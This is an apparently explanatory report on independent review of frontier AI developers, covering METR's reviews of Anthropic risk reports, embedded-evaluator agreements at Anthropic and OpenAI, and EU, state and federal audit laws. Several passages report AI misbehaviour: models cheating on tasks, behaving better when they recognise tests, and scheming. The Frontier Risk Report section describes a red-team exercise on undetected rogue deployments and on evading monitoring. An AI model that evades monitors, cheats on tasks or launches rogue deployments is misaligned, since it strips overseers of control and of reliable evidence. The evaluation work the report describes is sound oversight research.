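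METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone, but it also had its own test results, and the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR (2026) had reached a similar position in March on a separate report about sabotage by the same model. It accepted that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it worried that the model might behave better when it recognised a test. Weeks of public use without a major incident had made METR more confident in that case as well.

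That kind of evidence exists only after a release. If the reviewers had reported before the launch of Opus 4.6, they would have had less reason to agree with Anthropic and might have asked for much more information. The reviews tested the company's reasoning but came too late to inform its decision to release the model.

The reviews also covered only part of each report. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, assuming that models would automate it first. METR, one of the best-known evaluators in the field, thought this was likely to be right but did not investigate it deeply because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity, which is an example of the shortage of auditors. It also did not review the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons.

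The reviews have also varied in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of its August 2026 report and described their review as relatively lightweight. An audit at AAL-1, the lowest level, would normally include tests of the model, so this review arguably falls short of it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August report moderately reassuring, provided that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it". Reviewers who work only from the company's document can do little to remove that doubt.

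### The August report and the twofold threshold

METR had much more access when it reviewed another section of the August report, on the automation of research. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets it if it sees its models improving twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, or expects them to. AI must also be a plausible cause of the increase, rather than, for example, more computing power.

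Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that, in the public version of the August report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was a speedup of just below two times. The company thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded two.

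METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Anthropic's wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was literally true on that indicator, but METR judged that Anthropic had understated the acceleration and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An auditor who checked only whether each sentence was accurate might have let the original wording pass.

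The disagreement was substantive because the number two had consequences under Anthropic's policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold by then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, gave a more recent estimate of about twice the earlier pace, though Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

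Anthropic changed its public position that month. In an amended prospectus for investors, it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment, on November 10, it said it had determined that the threshold was met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it based this determination on the models it expected to build and on how fast it was advancing in general, not on what it had "observed from current models". The day before that amendment, Anthropic had said it did not think Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration.

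The dates don't establish that METR's review forced the change. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, says the "may imminently meet" filing came earlier in the week that METR published, so Anthropic was already moving towards the threshold in public before the review appeared. METR had been examining the company's evidence since August, and its questions may have influenced Anthropic's thinking, or both may have seen the same figures rising. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

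METR's correction became public nearly twelve weeks after the August report. Until then, outsiders had only the company's statement that the acceleration was below two, and could not know how close to two the private estimate was.

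## The view that outside evaluators should work inside the company

METR could correct Anthropic's account of its August figures only after the company had published it. An outside evaluator working inside the company might have objected while staff were still drafting the account. Advocates of embedded evaluation therefore want evaluators to have a desk, a company laptop and access close to an employee's, and to stay long enough to follow a model from training to release.

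### Why testing the finished model is not enough

Outside testers have often seen only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before its release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this misses some of the most severe risks. Apollo studies whether AI models scheme, or secretly pursue goals their developers don't share. A scheming model could do damage while the developer's employees are using it, often long before release. It might start unmonitored copies of itself or corrupt the training of its successor.

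Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. A tester with only a checkpoint can't find out whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff run the model, or what employees do when a monitor raises an alarm. Models also increasingly recognise tests. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the result is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary work, and the records of that work are inside the company.

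Apollo Research proposes, in a post listed under its *All Science Papers*, that outsiders assess whole training runs. They would study the later part of training, when developers reward a model for good answers, by comparing checkpoints, examining the practice tasks and rewards, and asking how staff responded to warning signs. Suppose the hypothetical chatbot for teenagers agrees with users who call themselves worthless. A team with the training records could find out when those replies began, and might discover that an automated grader had been giving higher marks to agreeable answers.

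Apollo Research has some evidence that training records are useful to evaluators. According to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over a user's instructions as training goes on. Someone who tested only the finished model would see the result of that trend but not its cause. However, Apollo did this research before it had a team inside OpenAI, so a developer can evidently share a good deal of training evidence without having outside evaluators work inside the company.

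Apollo also cites the Hugging Face breach, which tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught. An embedded evaluator might not have caught it either, since employees who saw the agents' message board let the tests continue. A specialist in misbehaving models might well have been more alarmed by the message board than the on-call staff were, but would still have had to be watching those tests and to reach someone willing to stop them. Apollo hopes to do embedded evaluation itself, so it has a stake in the argument.

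Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors placed in banks. Both can watch people take risks instead of reading about the risks later. But bank supervisors work for the state and banks can't choose them, whereas an embedded AI evaluator is there at the company's invitation.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR tried a version of this in the spring of 2026, before the breach. Its Frontier Risk Report, published in May, was about "rogue deployments", in which an AI model runs inside the company that built it without the company's knowledge. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes the report as the first systematic study of what newly trained models could do undetected through such deployments.

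METR learned how the four participating companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, used unreleased models internally. It also tested how well models could carry out the necessary steps. At Anthropic, it also embedded a staff member, David Rein, for three weeks. His task was to imagine being a malicious version of Claude and work out how to start a rogue deployment without getting caught. METR says the exercise covered a subset of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and uncovered several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic fixed one of them within a day.

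METR concluded that models at all four companies could start a small rogue deployment. The models also had something like a motive, because training rewards them for appearing to solve a task and extra computing power can help them do so. On one programming task, which METR had made very hard, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts.

Rein thought a deployment would be harder to keep hidden, and estimated that Anthropic would catch a misbehaving model within days, or at most weeks. He also wrote 32 strategies for getting past the company's monitoring, half of them effective and half not. Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at identifying the effective ones.

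This reassurance depends on the company acting on what it notices, and OpenAI was slow to do so before the Hugging Face breach. METR's findings also date from the spring, and newer models may be better at judging strategies.

The study is good evidence that some weaknesses are visible only from inside the company. A rogue deployment requires both a capable model and an opportunity, and the company's own habits create the opportunity. For example, employees often let AI agents use all of their permissions because approving each step is tedious. A customer testing the same model through an API could not discover this.

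Only Anthropic had an embedded tester, so its weaknesses are the best documented. 80,000 Hours warns against concluding that the company is unusually vulnerable. A developer that lets evaluators in can easily look worse than one that keeps them out, so developers may hesitate to go first.

### The pledges of September 2026

The breach seems to have reduced that hesitation. After its details became public, Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators. On September 12, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft posted in support of the idea too. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on September 18, links to all five posts. It links to none from Meta,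 although Meta had taken part in METR's study.

Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This pledge is much weaker than Altman's promise, because a developer could arguably keep it by giving an outside firm two weeks with a finished model. The difference became important in November, when OpenAI announced its programme and presented it as fulfilling the Accord.

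### What the agreements allow

Anthropic and OpenAI have since announced several agreements, and they differ a great deal:

| Evaluator and company | People and time | Systems and records | Contact with staff | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, announced in October 2026 | Nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Direct, according to Anthropic's general description of embedded evaluators | Risk assessments, including how far AI speeds up AI research |
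| Accenture at Anthropic | Team led by Accenture's AI business, Faculty; investment planned over five years | Access "comparable to an employee's", with details still open in September | Direct, on the same description | Attempts to make models misbehave, alignment, safeguards |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records | Pre-approved employees; OpenAI must know before substantive talks with others | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control |
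| Goodfire at OpenAI | A group of interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally | The internal workings of models | Close, since OpenAI's researchers are its main audience | Monitoring and debugging of training |
| METR at OpenAI | One assessment, and a second agreed in outline | Checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from one training run | Unclear | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
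| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, many past transcripts | An OpenAI point of contact | Whether OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating |

METR's arrangement at Anthropic is closest to what Altman promised. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) compares the team's access with that of the company's own risk assessors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic says it can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants evaluators to examine that material and tell the public what they conclude.

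Anthropic announced the Accenture agreement on September 18. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Accenture knows how businesses use AI and will bring that knowledge to its tests. Another evaluator, SecureBio, works on biological risks. In October, Anthropic was in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI explained in a September document what it wanted from outsiders. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the document, which is built around "safety cases", structured arguments that the company is managing the risks of some activity adequately. Each safety case includes the assumptions behind the argument and the risk that remains. OpenAI's staff would write the safety cases, and outsiders would check whether the evidence supports them, whether employees kept to the stated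 conditions, and whether training rewards a model for deception. OpenAI also wanted outsiders to attack its safeguards and to test under realistic conditions how agents behave when they meet restrictions.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four partners on November 16. Apollo's assignment follows the September plan closely. It will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert control, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but for now only on a single training run.

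Transluce has described its terms in the most detail, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They can also read the unedited reasoning that models write out as they work, and use some of their own tools and tests. They can ask for anything further, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report publicly what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It plans a fuller assessment in early 2027, although the two sides haven't settled the details.

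When outside evaluators work inside a company, its employees still build the safeguards, write the risk reports and safety cases, and decide whether to launch. Anthropic states that embedded evaluators do not reduce its accountability and that "the safety of our models remains our responsibility." This is sensible, because a company that could blame its evaluators for a bad release might take less care. It also means that evaluators have to persuade the company to act on their findings. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests missed most deception, it could complain to executives and to the board's Safety and Security Committee, but its published terms give it no say over a launch.

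Goodfire's role is more like an employee's than an auditor's. It will help OpenAI's researchers understand what happens inside their models so they can make the models safer, and it will publish some of what it learns. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may still be useful, but a parent or regulator will probably learn less from it than from a report by someone whose main job is to check the company.

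### OpenAI and the promise of employee-like access

Critics soon compared the OpenAI pilots with Altman's pledge. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk properly to employees, who she said "help you find your blind spots". She added that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

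The restriction on conversations could matter a great deal. An approved interview list works well if the evaluators already know whom they need. But the people who traced the agents' message board in June were on-call staff responding to a security alert, and someone drawing up a list beforehand might not have thought of them. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to others and seek official statements about things they have learned informally. That helps evaluators who have a lead to follow, but it does less for an employee with a worry, who would have to approach the evaluators knowing that they must involve OpenAI before the conversation gets far.

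In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, added the criticism that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had already said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Nightingale's researchers thought the team might not be able to reach a definitive finding. The claim that no model has attempted subversion during internal use seems especially hard to check with selected records, because one incident in the records Apollo doesn't see would make it false.

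OpenAI describes this as a first phase. The company told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said OpenAI was giving them "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use. OpenAI says it adjusts access to the needs of each assessment.

OpenAI's explanation has some merit. Six outsiders with a precise question and four months may well achieve more than six people who can open any file but don't know where to start, and every additional login is a security risk. The lack of standards is a weaker excuse, because Anthropic had pointed out the same gap in September and still gave METR much broader access a month later. The explanation also doesn't address the specific promise OpenAI's chief executive had made. Mowshowitz notes that the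 announcement referred to the Accord but left out Altman's pledge, which he takes as a sign that the company may be retreating from the pledge. But he also welcomes the pilots, because they are voluntary and OpenAI chose credible partners.

Outside evaluators with an employee's access can learn what employees know, but even employees don't know the answers to some important questions. METR's November assessment of the acceleration at Anthropic drew on extensive internal data, but METR reported that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about what it meant. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

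### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, whose AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for evaluations, wrote a letter listing what embedded evaluation needs to be credible. The letter came out two months before OpenAI's announcement and has more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories work for evaluators such as METR, Transluce and SecureBio, and so would benefit from the terms they recommend.

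The letter has five conditions. The agreements meet some of them:

| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent, with no other significant business with the company and no pay that depends on their findings | Apparently met by METR; not met by Accenture, a major customer | Largely met by Transluce, which accepts no payment; less clear for Goodfire |
| Several organisations with different expertise cover a range of risks | Largely met, with METR, SecureBio and Accenture | Partly met; there are four organisations, but all work on alignment and safeguards |
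| Evaluators can be open about methods, findings and terms, and can speak freely to the board | Partly met; METR publishes its results, subject to redaction | Partly met; Transluce can reach the board's safety committee, but can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Not met for Accenture's funding, which comes directly from Anthropic | Doubtful; the pilots are short, and a longer stay needs OpenAI's consent |
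| Access matches that of senior staff who do comparable risk assessments | Close to met for METR | Not met |

Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture on the day the Forum published its letter. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said that pooled or government money would be a better way to pay evaluators, but neither was available yet.

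The Forum would also like evaluators to be able to report disagreements with each other and with employees. This could be valuable at OpenAI, where METR and Apollo will both be looking for misbehaviour during training. If they reached different conclusions, readers could ask whether the cause was different methods or different access, which they couldn't do with a single evaluator's report.

The condition on retaliation is the hardest to judge from outside. A company that promises not to sue an evaluator over an unflattering report can still decline to invite the evaluator back. Transluce takes no money for the pilot, so OpenAI can't threaten its fee, but Transluce expects to return to OpenAI in 2027 with broader access and could lose that opportunity.

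### Subjects the agreements leave out

The announced agreements concentrate on models that deceive or work against their developers, misuse of models by criminals, and AI that speeds up its own development. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. None of the assignments in the table is about fairness, privacy or a product's effects on its users. Transluce's work on manipulation comes closest, since a manipulative chatbot could harm its users, but Transluce is assigned to review OpenAI's tests, not to study users.

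Companies have reasons to start with catastrophic risks. The possible harm is greater, and outsiders have been least able to see how companies use unreleased models internally. Expertise in other subjects is also available, however. Transluce also studies child safety, and the Forum's signatories include Joy Buolamwini, known for research on bias in facial recognition, and Mitch Prinstein, who co-directs a centre on technology and brain development. The letter calls for evaluators to examine "any significant incidents of real-world harm", which would include a chatbot encouraging a teenager's eating disorder.

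Embedding evaluators would arguably help more with some neglected subjects than with the ones companies have chosen. Outsiders can hardly study where training data comes from, for example, but an embedded evaluator could read the contracts with data suppliers and ask what the workers earned. For the teenage chatbot, the same evaluator could compare checkpoints to see when it began to serve speakers of a regional dialect less well, and find out whether anyone had tested for that before launch.

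Effects on users are harder to evaluate, because the best evidence is often in users' private conversations. The Forum's conditions allow companies to withhold sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties, and most teenagers would presumably want their conversations kept private. But a team studying whether the chatbot makes teenagers lonelier would need to know what they talk about with it and for how long. The company could remove names from the data, or run the evaluators' analysis itself and share only the totals. If it shared only the totals, the evaluators would again have to trust the company's staff to have run the analysis correctly.

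## The view that outside review needs legal force

OpenAI could give Apollo less access than Altman had promised because no law required the company to keep that promise. An invited evaluator can complain or leave, but can't force the company to hand over logs or stop a launch. Many legislators and campaigners, and some AI company leaders, therefore want laws that give outside reviewers a right of access and let a public authority block a dangerous model.

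### The case for compulsion

In September 2026, after a summer of incidents involving AI agents, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other advocacy groups wrote to US Senate leaders. They welcomed the companies' voluntary commitments but objected that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026). They wanted mandatory independent audits and safety standards set by the government.

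Voluntary review also misses companies that decline it, and careless developers are probably the least likely to agree to it. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas he had heard, and argued that only legislation would make every company accept them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic similarly wrote that a single company's defection could endanger the public even if all the others operated safely, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

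Competition strengthens the case for legal force. Stanton reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work. Rivals could use those two months to catch up. If a law imposed the same delay on everyone, a cautious company would lose much less by waiting.

A right of access would still leave the decision with the company. Axon announced its armed drones despite its ethics board's vote, and no outside evaluator could have forced OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Supporters of legal force therefore tend to want reviewers to have both access and the power to block a product, although a law could easily grant one without the other.

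### What the law requires now

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring outside review. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and others must do so in some other way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, while Meta refused.

The code's safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, requires signatories to arrange assurance for the board about risk management. It suggests that the head of internal audit provide this assurance, supported by an internal audit team or an equivalent, which is close to Schuett's proposal. Outside assurance about the company's processes is required only "as appropriate".

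The duty to have outsiders test the model is firmer. Signatories must bring in qualified independent evaluators in addition to running their own tests, with two exceptions:

1. The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the full process.
2. The company searched for qualified evaluators and could not find any. The code's example of a proper search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days.

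A company that uses no outside evaluator must justify this in its report to the European Commission's AI Office. The exceptions for similarly safe models and for a lack of qualified evaluators are sensible, since a minor update may not need a fresh review and there are few qualified evaluators. But the company itself first judges whether an exception applies. A developer that is too optimistic about its new model will also be too ready to call it similarly safe, and an outside evaluator could correct that kind of mistake.

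The AI Act gave the Commission power to enforce these rules from August 2, 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act does not generally require approval before release, so the Commission would probably issue such an order only after people had begun using the model.

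California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, though it could comply by stating that none were.

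SB 53 does more for reviewers inside the company. It protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so. The company must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a violation can cost up to $1 million. But the state would have trouble recognising many misleading statements. METR could judge that Anthropic had understated its acceleration in August only because it had seen the private figures.

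Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators had passed a version that banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments Hochul negotiated removed that ban and brought the act close to California's law. But New York gives companies less time to report serious incidents, 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days, and creates an office to oversee developers.

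| | EU code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary, but linked to binding law that the Commission can enforce | In force | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Main duty inside the company | Assess risks, and assign someone to assure the board | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Does it require an outside audit? | No, but it requires outside testing, with exceptions | No | No |
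| Can the authorities stop a release? | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model under the AI Act | It creates no such power | It creates no such power |

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, lists regular risk reports and regular use of independent evaluators among the ways it would go beyond the laws of California and New York.

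CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on rules that require companies to publish and implement safety frameworks. Such rules give a company's own promises some legal weight, but a company with a vague framework has little to comply with. Stelling and colleagues, who gave low scores to most of the frameworks they studied, note that legislators increasingly rely on these documents for accountability.

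These laws also do little for the parents of a teenager using the hypothetical chatbot. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that often misses talk of self-harm falls outside that definition. California's separate law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts but doesn't require an outsider to test whether the protocol works.

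### Testing by government institutes

Government institutes already test models before release, mostly by agreement with developers. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have worked this way. A developer gives the institute early access to a model, sometimes with certain safeguards switched off. The institute's staff measure what the model can do in fields such as biology and hacking, and try to get around its protections. They report privately to the developer, which decides what to fix and when to launch.

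In 2025, for example, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. Combined with another technique, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of the agent. In September, OpenAI wrote that it had fixed them within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Both institutes can draw on government knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that private evaluators rarely have, and they don't depend on a developer's fees.

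But under these agreements, the institutes can't demand a model, insist on more time, question employees against the company's wishes, or delay a release. In August 2025, Time reported that 60 British lawmakers had accused Google DeepMind of breaking a safety pledge. Google had given the British institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it to the public. The lawmakers could embarrass Google, but the institute had no legal means of getting the model earlier.

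The quick repair of ChatGPT Agent is good evidence that cooperation can work when a flaw is clear and easy to fix. It is weak evidence of what would happen if an institute wanted a company to give up a major launch.

### The American proposals

Three bills in Congress would go much further than current American law, as would the outline that Amodei published on November 30. None of them is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ more over who does the evaluating:

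| Proposal | Who evaluates | Where they sit | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Outside government; embedding is not a central feature | The government, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Outside government; embedding is not a central feature | The government, whose approval a developer needs before release |
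| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators | Inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary |
| Amodei's outline | Government agencies, organisations they license, or both; also embedded evaluators | Embedded evaluators inside the companies, with "roughly employee-like access" | The government, through a defined administrative process |

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23. Their original bill would have required large developers to undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It would also have set national standards to keep rules from varying by state, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state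 laws in place, but Obernolte has not formally joined it.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. It would create a licensing system, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, who had published an outline on November 19. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as public release, so they could have tested the unreleased model behind the Hugging Face breach.

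Amodei's outline would also let the government block training and internal use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he lists embedded evaluators among five elements that effective legislation should have, along with risk assessments, testing, and limits on the speed of AI development. He calls for companies to assess risks each time they start training a new frontier model or begin using one internally, which would give outside reviewers something to examine months before a launch.

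The prospects for such legislation are uncertain. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were received coldly outside his company.

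For now the White House relies on its voluntary Accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. On December 3 the six companies agreed that by December 31 each would form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They face no penalty for missing a deadline. The arrangement may spread outside auditing faster than any bill could, but the companies will hire their own auditors and can withdraw.

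California may act sooner than Congress. On December 7 Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reported on the Assure Act, which would require such auditors and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development. The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft from which the FRONTIER Act came, could still block the bill by overriding state laws on model development for three years. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that this override could conflict with some of California's new proposals.

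### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, offers some of the best evidence on what happens when a government requires AI audits. If an employer uses software that largely decides whom to hire or promote, an independent auditor must have checked the software for racial and gender bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software.

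*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports a test of compliance in which 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents an applicant should be able to find. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than one employer in twenty had visibly published an audit.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software at all. Others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. An employer whose recruiters glance at the software's scores before choosing could plausibly claim an exemption. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or is ignoring the law, a problem the study's title refers to. Employers also had a reason not to publish an audit, since one showing bias could help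 a rejected applicant sue.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office reviewed the city's enforcement of its hiring-software rules. The city agency in charge had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The agency relied on complaints to find violations but had received only two in about two years. Misdirected calls may be part of the reason, since the city's telephone helpline sent three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring software to the wrong place. Most applicants also would not have known that software had rejected them.

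Some of these problems would be easier to avoid when regulating AI developers. New York City has a huge number of employers, while the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. A regulator could keep track of five companies without waiting for complaints. Thresholds based on computing power or revenue are also harder to dispute than a definition that depends on how much a recruiter relies on a score.

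More worryingly, both the EU code and the New York law let companies judge whether a rule applies to them. A developer that calls its new model "similarly safe or safer" under the EU code is making much the same judgement as an employer that considers its software exempt from the New York law. The EU code improves on the New York law by making the company explain itself to a regulator, but someone at the regulator has to read the explanation and be willing to dispute it.

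Local Law 144 also doesn't require an employer to stop using software that an audit finds biased, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Under a similar law for AI developers, an auditor might accurately report the failures of the chatbot for teenagers, and the company could still sell it unchanged.

### Objections to legal force

Critics of regulation worry about capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. Leading developers have been keen to take part in the rulemaking. OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act in September (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing the race. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

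A company's support for a bill is weak evidence against it, since a company can have selfish reasons to support a good rule. The bill's contents are a better guide. In October, Politico published a draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they already were. The Next Web reported that the government would have had to convince a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent before it could block a release. In his outline six weeks later, Amodei called for blocking releases through an administrative process instead, which would probably be much easier to use. The public criticism may have contributed to this change, though Anthropic could also have had other reasons.

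A stronger objection is that the law would take effect too slowly. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. At the release pace estimated by Gomez and colleagues, a developer could bring out four or five major models before the evaluators started work. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues that nobody can write perfect, permanent rules. In a statement quoted by Capitol Releases, he favours a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. This would let testing methods change without new legislation, but Congress would first have to create the system.

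Governments also have few people who can assess AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology says that a rule holding back models until CAISI has assessed them would bind only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. The usual answer is to license private evaluators, but the Institute points out that this would require building a new industry almost from scratch, while a government team might be faster and more independent with so few developers to cover. That seems persuasive for the most dangerous capabilities, where the government already has much of the expertise. It seems less persuasive for a chatbot for teenagers, because an agency that hired weapons specialists would still need to find child psychologists.

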